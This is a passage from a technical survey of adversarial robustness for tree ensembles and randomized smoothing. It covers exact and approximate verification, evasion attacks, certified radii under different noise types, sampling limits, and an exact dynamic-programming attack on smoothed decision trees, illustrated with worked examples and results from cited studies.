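Each item in the knapsack problem becomes a feature with one stump. The ensemble's total starts at the target value D, and moving a feature across its threshold lowers the total by the item's value. The distance to the threshold is the item's weight to the power 1/p, and the attacker's radius is the capacity C to the power 1/p. Suppose p is 2, the weights are 4, 9 and 16, the values are 3, 4 and 6, C is 13 and D is 7. The thresholds are at distances 2, 3 and 4, and the radius is √13. Crossing the thresholds for the two lighter items takes a squared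 distance of 4 + 9 = 13, which is exactly the attacker's limit, and lowers the total from 7 to 0, which counts as a changed answer here. The attack succeeds because those two items solve the knapsack problem. A fast exact verifier could therefore be used to solve any knapsack problem fast.

This also helps explain why l0 and l-infinity are easier. Under l0, every item has the same weight, so the attacker takes the most valuable ones. Under l-infinity, the features don't share a budget, so the attacker doesn't have to trade one off against another.

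An exact check is impractical for large cases, so Wang and colleagues adapt dynamic programming, which also finds the worst attack on a smoothed tree. Their program fills in a table of the lowest total an attacker can reach by using a given budget on the first j features. To add another feature, it tries every way of dividing the budget between the new feature and the earlier ones, and keeps the lowest total. There are infinitely many possible budgets, so the program uses a grid of evenly spaced values and always rounds in the attacker's favour.

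The rounding makes the method sound but incomplete. For example, suppose a total of 3 must stay positive, the l1 radius is 1, and each of two features can lower the total by 2 if it moves by 0.52. Both changes together require a distance of 1.04, so the input is safe. With a grid spacing of 0.1, rounding makes both changes appear to fit within the radius, so the program can't certify the input. It can certify the input with a spacing of 0.01.

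The loss was small in practice when Wang and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 stumps on five datasets under l1. The share of test inputs that were misclassified or not certified was at most 0.1 percentage points higher than with the exact solver, and the program was 40 to 120 times faster. Their exact l0 check showed that robust training for l-infinity did not reliably protect the ensembles against l0 attacks. On the diabetes data, every test input was either already misclassified or could be pushed into the wrong class by changing one feature, compared with only 4.5% on images of 1s and 5s.

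### A search that gives bounds at any time

The multi-level method has only a few stages, and each takes much more computation than the last. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) divides the work into much smaller steps. Its program, Veritas, searches for the highest total an attacker can reach within a fixed radius, assuming the original total is negative.

Veritas builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. It estimates the highest total each partial combination can reach by adding the values of the chosen leaves and, for every remaining tree, the highest value among the leaves that still overlap with all the chosen ones. It then extends the partial combination with the highest estimate. The estimate is never too low, so the first combination it completes is the true maximum. If time runs out first, the highest remaining estimate is still an upper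 bound on the total. When that bound is negative, the input is certified.

In the example with an l-infinity radius of 2, the first estimate is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Choosing A1 gives −2 + 3 − 2 = −1. Choosing A2 rules out B1 and gives 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. Both totals are negative, so one step is enough to prove the input safe. At a radius of 3.5, the attacker can also reach C2, and the search finds a complete combination with a total of 4. The box for that combination contains an actual attack, such as u = 4 and v = 8.1.

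To find attacks sooner, Veritas can multiply the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor below 1, which favours combinations that are nearly complete. The first combination it completes may not be the best, but it corresponds to a real input, and if its total is positive, that input is a successful attack. Veritas can therefore supply a proof and an attack from the same search, and the gap between them shrinks as it runs.

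Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the multi-level method on MNIST, using 50 trees for each digit. They ran 1,260 binary searches, each of which needed ten bounds. Veritas gave a tighter bound every time, and in 98% of cases it reached the other method's best bound sooner. In 99% of the searches, it proved that its final radius was the best possible by finding an attack just beyond it. These tests used fairly shallow trees and small regions. For much larger regions, or the whole input space, the search often ended with a gap between the upper and lower bounds.

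Earlier attacks on a model can make later ones faster to find. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, noticed that attacks on different inputs tend to change the same few features. In 10,000 attacks on each of two models, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks. They therefore search only the features that change often and hold the rest fixed, which removes many branches from the trees. Any attack found on the reduced ensemble also works on the full one. If the reduced search finds no attack, one that changes a fixed feature may still exist, so their safer version then runs the full search. Across the two versions, the integer program and Veritas ran 7.7 times faster on average, and up to 35 times faster.

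### Fast attacks

An attacker who needs only one successful change doesn't need the proof. Kantchelian and colleagues give a greedy attack for l0 that repeatedly changes the single feature that helps most until the answer flips. Finding that feature quickly is hard. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 15 tests each has up to 15,000 thresholds to try, and running all the trees for each one would take up to 15 million tree evaluations.

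Their method, symbolic prediction, avoids this by sending an input with one unspecified change down each tree. It follows both branches of a test if changing one feature would allow it, and drops a branch as soon as that branch would require changing two. Each leaf it reaches yields a feature, a range of new values and the effect on that tree's output. The method then combines these results across the trees to find the best change. It visits each node at most once, or about 31,000 nodes in total for the ensemble above.

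The greedy attack can go wrong when no single change makes progress. In the five-feature tree, two flips change the answer for (1,0,0,0,1), but no first flip has any visible effect. If the attack flips x4 first, then x1 and x5, it uses three flips instead of two.

Kantchelian and colleagues used this attack to train a more robust model, a method they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they altered every training image by up to 28 pixels to fool the current ensemble, then trained the new tree on both the original and the altered images. In 1,000 rounds, they generated more than 11 million altered images. The final model misclassified 0.20% of the test set, slightly less than the original boosted trees, and had higher l0 scores than any other model in the study. But it was easier to fool than the original under l1, l2 and l-infinity.

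Even the l0 result is somewhat uncertain. The exact solver had not finished after a day on the new model, so the study reports the best attack found within an hour. Smaller attacks may exist, and the solver's long running time doesn't necessarily mean the model is harder to fool.

The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) starts from an input that already gets the wrong answer, which may be far from the original, and moves it closer. It describes an input's position by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves the input reaches, one per tree. At each step, the attack considers tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree, discarding those that no input can reach and those that would restore the original answer. It then moves to the tuple whose box, the region of inputs that reach all its leaves, is nearest to the original input.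 It stops when no neighbouring tuple is nearer.

Moving from leaf to leaf lets the attack jump across regions of constant output, where an attack that takes small steps in the input space can get stuck. The leaf-to-leaf attack can still stop too early if the only way to get closer is to change the leaves of several trees at once. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by trying 20 starting points and adding random changes at the end.

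They attacked the same boosted models that Chen and colleagues had verified. Because the two studies averaged over different test inputs, the table gives each result as a fraction of the exact minimum in its own study. All results use the l-infinity norm. Times are per input, and a range in the last column means the two studies recorded different times.

| Data | Certified radius, as a fraction of the minimum | Attack distance, as a fraction of the minimum | Time for certificate | Time for attack | Time for exact solver |
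|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 2.07 | 5 s | 0.24 s | 6 min |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 0.86 | 2.15 | 12 s | 0.37 s | 15–19 min |
| Web spam | 0.66 | 1.25 | 0.4 s | 0.05 s | 28–47 s |
| Covertype (forest data) | 0.79 | 1.14 | 3 s | 0.04 s | 6–10 min |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1 s | 0.04 s | 52–68 min |

Using only this attack would make the MNIST model look twice as robust as it is, while using only the certificate would understate the web-spam model's robustness by a third. Detecting either error requires the exact minimum. The leaf-tuple attack did better on random forests, where its l2 distance was within 7% of the minimum on eight datasets.

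### When a weak attack makes a model look strong

Other attacks can end up much further from the minimum change. On the MNIST model, Zhang and colleagues found that two general-purpose attacks, which use only the model's outputs, needed changes 8 and 14 times the minimum. The problem is worst for attacks that try to estimate a gradient, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) shows for cybersecurity classifiers.

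The attacks targeted XGBoost models and random forests on four datasets of phishing websites and network traffic. One attack, ZOO, changes each feature slightly, estimates a gradient from the effect on the model's error, and moves in the direction that seems to increase the error. Inside a leaf box the estimated gradient is zero, so ZOO moves in an essentially random direction. Square Attack tries random changes to groups of features and keeps those that increase the error, without estimating a gradient.

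The study scores each model by its average accuracy as the attacker's l-infinity radius grows from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The XGBoost model for phishing websites had an accuracy of 0.981 without an attack. It scored only 0.362 under Square Attack but 0.980 under ZOO, so testing with ZOO alone would make the model look almost perfectly robust.

| Data, XGBoost models | Accuracy with no attack | Score under ZOO | Score under Square Attack |
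|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusions) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 |

The gap is not due to bad luck or too few attempts. Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the average gap was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset. ZOO made 980 queries to the 48-feature phishing model at each radius, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 did not lower that model's score. ZOO was slightly more effective against random forests, but Square Attack was still stronger on all four datasets.

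Square Attack can miss successful attacks, so 0.362 is only an upper limit on the phishing model's worst-case score. However, the study let every feature change independently, so some of the successful attacks may use combinations of values that no real website or network connection could have.

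## What does randomized smoothing guarantee for any classifier?

A smoothed classifier returns the class its base classifier is most likely to predict when the input is randomly perturbed. If f is the base classifier and φ(x) is a noisy copy of the input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class c with the highest probability Pr(f(φ(x)) = c), and p is that highest probability.

Suppose an applicant has no missed payments, and the lender adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 only to the applicant's income. Without noise, the tree's output jumps from "reject" to "approve" just above an income of 30. With noise, the probability of "approve" rises gradually, from 50% at an income of 30 to 54% at 31 and 84% at 40.

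The probability changes slowly because the noisy copies of similar inputs mostly land in the same places. The tree gives a noisy income of 37 the same answer whether the true income was 30 or 31, so the two probabilities can differ only as much as the two distributions of noisy copies do. These distributions overlap by 96%, so no base classifier's probability can change by more than 4 percentage points between 30 and 31, however often its output jumps.

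The smoothed classifier's answer still switches abruptly when p, the probability of "approve", crosses 50%. But p can now be used to calculate a minimum distance from the input to that switch. If p is 84% and no change within some radius can lower it by more than 30 points, p stays at 54% or higher, so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same within that radius.

### Gaussian and uniform noise

The first certificates of this kind came from differential privacy, a framework for adding noise to a computation on a database so that no single record has much effect on the result. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated the pixels of an image as the records. In the simplest version, the noise guarantees that a small change to the image can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The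 prediction then cannot change if the top class's probability is more than e^(2ε) times that of every other class. The exponent is 2ε because the change could divide the top class's probability by e^ε and multiply a rival's by e^ε.

This condition is sufficient but stricter than it needs to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit for Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ to each feature. If p is above ½, the smoothed answer is constant within an l2 radius of

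σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so the radius is 0 at p = 0.5, σ at p = 0.841 and 2σ at p = 0.977.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues find, among all base classifiers with probability p at the original input, the one whose probability falls most when the input moves. That classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. Moving the input a distance δ towards the boundary lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which reaches ½ when δ equals σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier with the same p has a probability at least as high after the same move.

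When only income varies, the lender's tree has a flat boundary of this type. At an income of 40, p is 0.841 and the certified radius is 10, which is exactly the distance to the threshold. For a base classifier with a more complicated boundary, p doesn't determine the boundary's shape, so the certified radius has to hold for the worst-case shape consistent with p.

The theorem holds regardless of how the base classifier was trained, but p will be high only if it performs well on noisy inputs. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier on noisy images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one of their smoothed networks had a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5, and an accuracy of 67% with no attack.

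Other types of noise suit other distances. Lee and colleagues analyze uniform noise, which adds a random amount between −γ and γ to each feature, so the noisy copies fill a cube evenly. Moving the input by r along one feature shifts the cube and leaves a share r/(2γ) of the original copies outside it. In the worst case, the base classifier returns the top class on all the copies that drop out and a different class on those that replace them. The top class's probability then falls from p to p − r/(2γ), which stays above ½ if r is less than γ(2p − 1), the certified l1 radius. This radius is 8 if γ is 10 and p is 0.9, and it cannot exceed γ. Spreading the same l1 change over several features doesn't help an attacker, because the original and shifted cubes would then overlap more.

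Under l-infinity, an attacker can move every feature by the full radius, and the overlap shrinks quickly as features are added. The certified radius for d features is 2γ − 2γ(1.5 − p)^(1/d). With the same γ and p, the radius is 8 for one feature and 0.1 for 100.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) show in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that, for a wide family of symmetric noise distributions including the Gaussian and the uniform, the certified l1 radius is the value that the noise on one feature stays below with probability p. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy at an l1 radius of 1 was 49% with uniform noise and 40% with Laplace noise, an earlier choice for l1 that has a sharp peak at zero. At a radius of 4, it was 25% with uniform noise and 14% with Laplace noise.

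The same paper proves that with any noise, not just uniform noise, a certificate based only on the class probabilities is limited to an l-infinity radius that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

### The worst classifier for one changed feature

For binary features, Lee and colleagues use noise that independently keeps each feature's value with probability α and flips it with probability β = 1 − α. Suppose an attacker changes one feature of x to produce x̄. If we know only that the top class has probability p at x, how low could its probability be at x̄?

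The noise acts the same way on every feature that x and x̄ share, so only the changed feature matters. The possible noisy copies fall into two groups, shown here for α = 0.75.

| Changed feature in the noisy copy | Probability starting from x | Probability starting from x̄ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| has its value in x | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| has its value in x̄ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/3 |

The worst base classifier returns the top class on copies whose total probability is p when starting from x and as small as possible when starting from x̄. To construct it, we go through the groups from the highest likelihood ratio to the lowest and assign the top class until their total probability from x reaches p. The same argument proves the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, which states that the best test between two hypotheses ranks outcomes by their likelihood ratio.

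If p is above α, the first group accounts for α of the total and contributes β to the probability at x̄. The remaining p − α has to come from the second group, where every unit of probability at x brings α/β units at x̄. The lowest possible probability at x̄ is therefore

β + (p − α) · α/β.

The smoothed answer is certified against any single flip if this bound is above ½. With α = 0.75, p must be above 0.8333. If p is α or less, the bound is at most β, which is below ½ when features are more likely to be kept than flipped, so the bound can't certify anything in that case.

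For the five-feature tree at the input (1,1,1,1,1), following the tree's branches gives an exact p of 0.832. The bound is 0.25 + 0.082 × 3 = 0.496, so the certificate narrowly fails.

This failure only proves that one flip could change the answer for some classifier with the same p, not necessarily for the smoothed tree. One such classifier always answers 1 if the changed feature has its original value, and otherwise answers 1 with probability 0.328. Its overall probability of answering 1 is 0.832 at x and 0.496 at x̄. The five-feature tree behaves quite differently, but a bound calculated from p alone, called a classifier-agnostic bound, must hold for both.

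This still improves on the earlier privacy-based condition. When α is 0.75, one flip can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 3. Lecuyer and colleagues' condition therefore requires the top class to be more than 3² = 9 times as likely as the other class, so p must be above 0.9 instead of 0.8333.

### Larger radii

When the attacker changes two features, there are three groups of noisy copies, depending on how many of the two the noise flips. With α = 0.75, the groups are:

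| Flips among the two changed features | Probability starting from x | Probability starting from x̄ | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 1/9 |

The first two groups together contribute 0.4375 at x̄. The other 0.0625 needed to reach ½ comes from the third group, and adds only 0.0625/9 ≈ 0.007 to the probability at x. For a certificate at radius 2, p must therefore exceed 0.5625 + 0.375 + 0.007 ≈ 0.944.

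These thresholds depend on the noise and the radius, but not on the model or the input, so Lee and colleagues calculate them once and store them. To certify an input, a program finds p and looks up the largest radius whose threshold is below p.

One could instead add Gaussian noise to binary features and use Cohen and colleagues' formula, because r flips are an l2 distance of √r. Rounding each noisy value to 0 or 1 turns Gaussian noise into exactly the same random flips, with α = Φ(0.5/σ), so α = 0.75 corresponds to σ = 0.74. But the Gaussian certificate requires a higher p at every radius:

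| l0 radius | p needed with the discrete certificate | p needed with the Gaussian certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.911 |
| 2 | 0.944 | 0.972 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.990 |

The Gaussian certificate is weaker because it has to hold for base classifiers that use the exact noisy values, such as 0.9 or 1.3. The discrete certificate can exclude these classifiers because its base classifier only receives zeros and ones.

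Lee and colleagues' calculation takes more work than the one in the tables above because it covers all d features. It groups the noisy copies by the number of flips needed to reach them from x and the number needed from x̄, which gives up to (d + 1)² groups. It calculates each group's size with a counting formula, sorts the groups by likelihood ratio, and adds them up until their total probability at x̄ reaches ½. The method also handles features with more than two values, such as a pixel with 256 brightness levels.

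The individual probabilities are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. With a keep probability of 0.2, the chance that the noise leaves all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph unchanged is about 10^−105,000, while the smallest positive standard floating-point number is about 10^−324. Logarithms would avoid this problem but introduce rounding errors of unknown size, which could make a certificate false. Lee and colleagues therefore choose α as an exact fraction and do the whole calculation in very large integers, rounding the final threshold up. This takes less than a second for images of handwritten digits, but about four days for each α and radius on ImageNet.

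*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) obtains the same certificate in 2.5 milliseconds. Its method ignores every feature that x and x̄ share, as in the tables above, so binary data with r changed features gives only r + 1 groups, however many features the data has.

They also let ones and zeros have different flip probabilities. This helps with sparse data, where almost every feature is 0 and a single flip probability would add far more random ones than there were real ones. One of their experiments used a neural network that classifies scientific papers in the Cora-ML citation network. Flipping every attribute of the papers with probability 0.1 gave an average certified radius of 2.03. Flipping ones with probability 0.6 and zeros with probability 0.01 raised this to 9.99 against an attacker who can only remove ones, and to 3.38 against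 an attacker who can only add them.

### How much the bound misses

The classifier-agnostic bound is tight, meaning that no method using only p can certify more, but it can still greatly understate a particular model's robustness. Lee and colleagues measured the gap for a smoothed neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits in which every pixel is black or white. They tried every possible change to one or two of the 784 pixels, more than 300,000 changes per image.

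At radius 1, the exhaustive search found that the network was correct and robust on 95.4% of the test images, and the bound certified 92.1%. At radius 2, the true figure was 92.6%, but the bound certified only 77.4%, so the gap grew from about 3 percentage points to about 15. The Gaussian certificate covered only 83.0% of the images at radius 1 and 55.7% at radius 2 on the same network.

The keep probability in this experiment was 0.8, so the thresholds for p were 0.875 at radius 1 and 0.969 at radius 2. An image with p = 0.95 is therefore certified for one changed pixel but not for two, even if no pair of pixels has much effect on the network. An exhaustive search can certify such images, but the number of combinations makes it impractical beyond small radii. The alternative is to use some of the base classifier's structure, which is easier for a tree than for a neural network.

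### Estimating p by sampling

The certificates above assume that p is known. For neural networks and many forests, p can't be calculated exactly, so it has to be estimated by running the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input.

Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class. They then draw 100,000 new copies and count how many get that class. They use new copies because the guessed class may have come first partly by luck. From the count, they calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, a value that the true p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. They use this bound in place of p, which is safe because a lower p always gives a smaller radius. If the bound is not above ½, the program abstains. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each input.

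The number of noisy copies sampled can determine whether an input gets a certificate. Suppose 85% of the copies get the top class and the threshold is 0.8333, the value for one flip with α = 0.75. The lower bound on the top class's probability is about 0.81 with 1,000 copies, which is too low for a certificate, and about 0.839 with 10,000, which is high enough.

Making a prediction without a certificate takes fewer samples, because the program only has to identify the most likely class. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image with 100,000 samples, but only 0.15 seconds to make a prediction with 100. The program abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker may be able to cause more abstentions, even within the certified radius, by moving an input to a point where two classes are almost equally likely. The certificate only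 guarantees that the top class's probability stays above ½, and a small sample may not be enough to identify that class.

Sampling also limits how large a certified radius can be. Even if all n samples agree, p could still be slightly below 1, and its 99.9% lower bound is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 samples this bound is 0.99993, so the Gaussian radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. For 200 samples it is 0.966, which limits the radius to about 1.8σ. These limits apply even to a base classifier that gives the same answer everywhere and so can't be attacked. For binary features with α = 0.75, the largest possible certified radius is 13 flips with 100,000 samples and 3 flips with 200.

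Lee and colleagues' ImageNet results, which also use 100,000 samples, show this limit. With a keep probability of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38.8% at radius 2 and zero at radius 3, because a certificate at radius 3 requires p to be above about 0.99999, which is too high to establish with that many samples. Reducing the keep probability to 0.2 allowed them to certify 17.6% of images at radius 7, but accuracy with no attack fell from 66.6% to 52.4%.

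Rounding errors can make a sampled certificate false. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a one-line classifier that subtracts a fixed number from its input, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it always would, but on a computer, rounding sometimes changes the last digits, and these reveal which input the noise was added to. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs can then be told apart, although the proof assumes that they overlap. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around one input, even though the smoothed classifier gave a different answer about 0.8 away.

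Voráček and Hein found no substantial errors of this kind in the ordinary image classifiers they tested, but point out that a company could exploit the flaw to obtain fake certificates. They also give a corrected procedure that adds almost no overhead for images. Noise that flips binary features avoids this problem because every noisy value is exactly 0 or 1.

Several methods from 2026 need fewer samples, mostly because they accept a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a faster test calibrated on typical inputs. In an ImageNet experiment, after 50 runs of the network to choose the answer, the test needed one more run instead of 1,950. It approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for standard smoothing. The guarantee is an average over future inputs. At most 5% of them should be approved when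 an attack has changed the prediction, but there is no proof for any individual input.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities directly, then subtracts a safety margin. One run of this network replaces up to 10,000 noisy runs, and its certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of the sampled version. Counting training, the method saves computation after about 100,000 queries. Its guarantee holds with high probability over typical inputs, so it could fail consistently on an unusual input.

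In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) instead estimate mathematically how noise spreads through the network, then sample from a much simpler distribution. This reduced the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold on standard hardware and made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. The method assumes that the network's internal features respond almost linearly to small changes in the input. It can't be applied directly to a decision tree, because a tree's output stays constant until the input crosses a threshold.

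## How is the worst attack on a smoothed decision tree computed exactly?

For a smoothed decision tree with binary features, Lee and colleagues calculate the exact probability p of the top class, and then the lowest value an attacker can reduce it to by flipping up to r features. This avoids two problems with smoothing a neural network, where estimating p takes thousands of noisy copies of the input and the certificate must hold for every classifier with that p. Their method requires a tree that tests each feature at most once in the whole tree.

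### Every test becomes a coin toss

The score of a smoothed tree at an input is the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets the answer 1. The smoothed tree answers 1 if the score is above ½ and 0 if it is below.

The noise keeps each feature with probability α and flips it with probability β. At each test, there is therefore a probability α that a noisy copy takes the same branch as the original input would, and a probability β that it takes the other branch. Noisy copies of the same input can follow different paths and reach every leaf.

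Lee and colleagues calculate the score from the leaves up to the root. A leaf's score is its answer, 0 or 1. The score of any other node is

w₁ · (score of the branch for 1) + w₀ · (score of the branch for 0),

where w₁ and w₀ are the probabilities that a noisy copy takes each branch. The root's score is the score of the whole tree.

In the five-feature tree, if x1 = 0, the tree tests x5. If x1 = 1, it tests x2, x3 and x4 in order, and outputs 1 as soon as x2 or x3 is 0. At the input (1,1,1,1,1) with α = 0.75, each test takes the branch for 1 with probability 0.75.

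| Node | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| x5 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 | 0.75 |
| x4 | 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 | 0.75 |
| x3 | 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 1 | 0.8125 |
| x2 | 0.75 × 0.8125 + 0.25 × 1 | 0.8594 |
| x1 (root) | 0.75 × 0.8594 + 0.25 × 0.75 | 0.8320 |

The smoothed tree therefore answers 1, with a score of 0.832.

This calculation visits each node once. A full tree with ten levels of tests has 1,023 test nodes, while sending 100,000 noisy copies through it would take a million tests and give only an estimate. Because the score is exact, there is no confidence level to choose and no need to abstain unless the score is exactly ½. Each path contributes at most one factor per level, so the calculation also doesn't need the very large integers that the classifier-agnostic bound requires for photographs.

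### How the attacker divides the flips

Because noisy copies of the input go down both branches of every test, an attacker can lower the score by flipping features in both. The difficulty is deciding how many features to flip in each branch, and whether to flip the tested feature itself.

Lee and colleagues compute the worst attack exactly with dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the stored results in larger ones. For each node i and budget r, their program stores adv[i,r], the lowest score at that node if the attacker flips at most r of the features tested there or below. At a leaf, adv[i,r] is the leaf's answer for every r, because a leaf tests no features.

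At any other node, let i₁ be the next node when the tested feature is 1, and i₀ the next node when it is 0. The attacker has two options.

- **Leave the node's own feature alone.** All r flips are then available below. If s of them go to the branch for 1, the score is w₁ · adv[i₁, s] + w₀ · adv[i₀, r − s].
- **Flip the node's own feature.** This uses one flip and swaps the two probabilities. The score is w₀ · adv[i₁, s] + w₁ · adv[i₀, r − 1 − s].

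The program tries every possible s in both cases and stores the lowest result. When it reaches the root, adv[root, r] is the lowest score the attacker can achieve within radius r. If that score is above ½, no attack within the radius changes the answer from 1. If it is below ½, a successful attack exists, and the program can recover it by recording which choice gave the minimum at each node.

The two subtrees of a restricted tree share no features, so a flip in one can't affect the other. Because w₁ and w₀ are both positive, the lowest total for any division of the flips comes from the lowest score in each subtree. The program can therefore keep a single number for each node and budget. The budget is a whole number, so the program can check every division without the rounding that made the earlier program for stump ensembles incomplete.

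If the smoothed answer for an input is 0, the attacker wants to raise the score. The same program handles this case if we swap the answers 0 and 1 in the leaves, since raising the probability of 1 is the same as lowering the probability of 0.

For each test and budget r, there are r + 1 ways to leave the feature alone and r ways to flip it. Over all budgets from 0 to R, this adds up to (R + 1)² combinations per test, so the total work grows with the number of nodes times R². A tree with 1,023 tests needs about 16,000 combinations for radius 3. The same run gives the results for every smaller radius.

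### A missing row in the pseudocode

The pseudocode fills in adv[i,r] only for budgets of 1 or more, but its formulas also use adv[i,0]. These entries must contain the plain scores, since an attacker with no flips can't change anything. Starting the loops at 0 instead of 1 fixes the problem. At r = 0, the attacker can't flip the node's own feature, so the recursion reduces to the one for the plain score.

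The omission could easily confuse someone who implements the method. In a language that fills new tables with zeros, the program would give an unattacked subtree a score of 0. The root's score in the running example would then be 0 at radius 1, and the program would certify nothing, which is at least a conservative error. Lee and colleagues have published their code for the image experiments but ask readers to contact them for the decision-tree code, so the pseudocode is the main public description of the method.

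### The running example, node by node

For the input (1,1,1,1,1), the program fills in the following table from top to bottom.

| Node | No flips | At most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | 0.7500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| x4 | 0.7500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| x3 | 0.8125 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| x2 | 0.8594 | 0.5781 | 0.5781 | 0.5781 |
| x1 (root) | 0.8320 | 0.6211 | 0.4023 | 0.3320 |

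At x4 and x5, one flip reduces the score from 0.75 to 0.25, and further flips have no effect. At x3, the attacker can use one flip on x4, which gives a score of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4375. Flipping x3 would send more noisy copies to a leaf with the answer 1 and raise the score to 0.9375. Similarly, at x2, flipping x4 gives 0.5781 and flipping x2 gives 0.9531.

With one flip, the root has three options:

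- Spend it in the branch for 1, on x4: 0.75 × 0.5781 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.621.
- Spend it in the branch for 0, on x5: 0.75 × 0.8594 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.707.
- Spend it on x1: 0.25 × 0.8594 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.777.

The worst single flip is x4. It leaves the score at 0.621, so the program certifies the answer at radius 1.

The classifier-agnostic bound was only 0.496 here because it allows for a classifier where a single flip triples the whole probability of the wrong answer. In the five-feature tree, this probability is 0.168, of which 0.105 comes from the leaf that requires x4 = 0 and 0.063 from the leaf that requires x5 = 0. Flipping x4 triples only the first part and flipping x5 only the second, so no single flip triples both, and the smoothed tree is safe.

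With two flips, the root has five options.

| Flips the attacker makes | Score |
|---|---|
| up to two in the branch for 1 (best: x4 alone) | 0.621 |
| one in each branch (x4 and x5) | 0.496 |
| up to two in the branch for 0 (x5 alone) | 0.707 |
| x1, and one in the branch for 1 (x4) | 0.707 |
| x1, and one in the branch for 0 (x5) | 0.402 |

The worst pair to change is x1 and x5. After the change, most noisy copies take the branch for 0, and most of those have x5 = 0. The score is 0.402, which is below ½, so the smoothed answer changes. The smoothed tree's certified radius at this input is therefore exactly 1, so a better verifier could not raise it.

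A third flip, of x4, lowers the score to 0.332. This is the lowest possible score, because flipping x2 or x3 as well would raise it.

### Why greedy search can miss the worst attack

A greedy attacker makes the flip that lowers the score most, then adds the best second flip. From (1,1,1,1,1), it first flips x4, which gives 0.621, and then x5, which gives 0.496. The exact search finds a pair that gives 0.402, which the greedy attacker misses because the pair doesn't include x4.

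The greedy attacker fails because the effect of flipping x1 depends on the scores of the branches below it. Flipping the feature that a node tests moves a share α − β of the noisy copies, here half of them, from one branch to the other, so the score changes by half the difference between the branches' scores. On the original input, the branch for 1 scores 0.859 and the branch for 0 scores 0.75, so flipping x1 lowers the score by only 0.055. Once x5 has changed, the branch for 0 scores 0.25, and flipping x1 lowers the total by 0.305.

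After the greedy attacker flips x4, the branch for 1 has a lower score than the branch for 0. Flipping x1 would now raise the total from 0.621 to 0.707, so the greedy attacker rejects it.

By contrast, the effects of flips in separate branches add up as long as the attacker doesn't flip a feature above them. Flipping x4 lowers the score by 0.211, flipping x5 lowers it by 0.125, and flipping both lowers it by 0.336. Greedy search tends to fail when the best attack flips both a feature and another feature tested below it.

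With α = 0.75, the greedy pair still changes the answer, because 0.496 is just under ½. With α = 0.74, the greedy attacker again flips x4 and x5 but reaches only 0.508, which doesn't change the answer, while flipping x1 and x5 gives 0.415, which does. Greedy search would therefore suggest that the smallest attack needs three flips, when two are enough. Exact search is so fast on a smoothed restricted tree that there is little reason to use greedy search.

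The exact program can also handle some limits on the attacker. If the attacker can't change a feature, the program leaves out the option of flipping it. With x1 fixed in the running example, the worst pair becomes x4 and x5, and its score of 0.496 is the true minimum. The noise can have a different flip probability for each feature, since the program looks up the probabilities separately at every test.

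### Why each feature may appear only once

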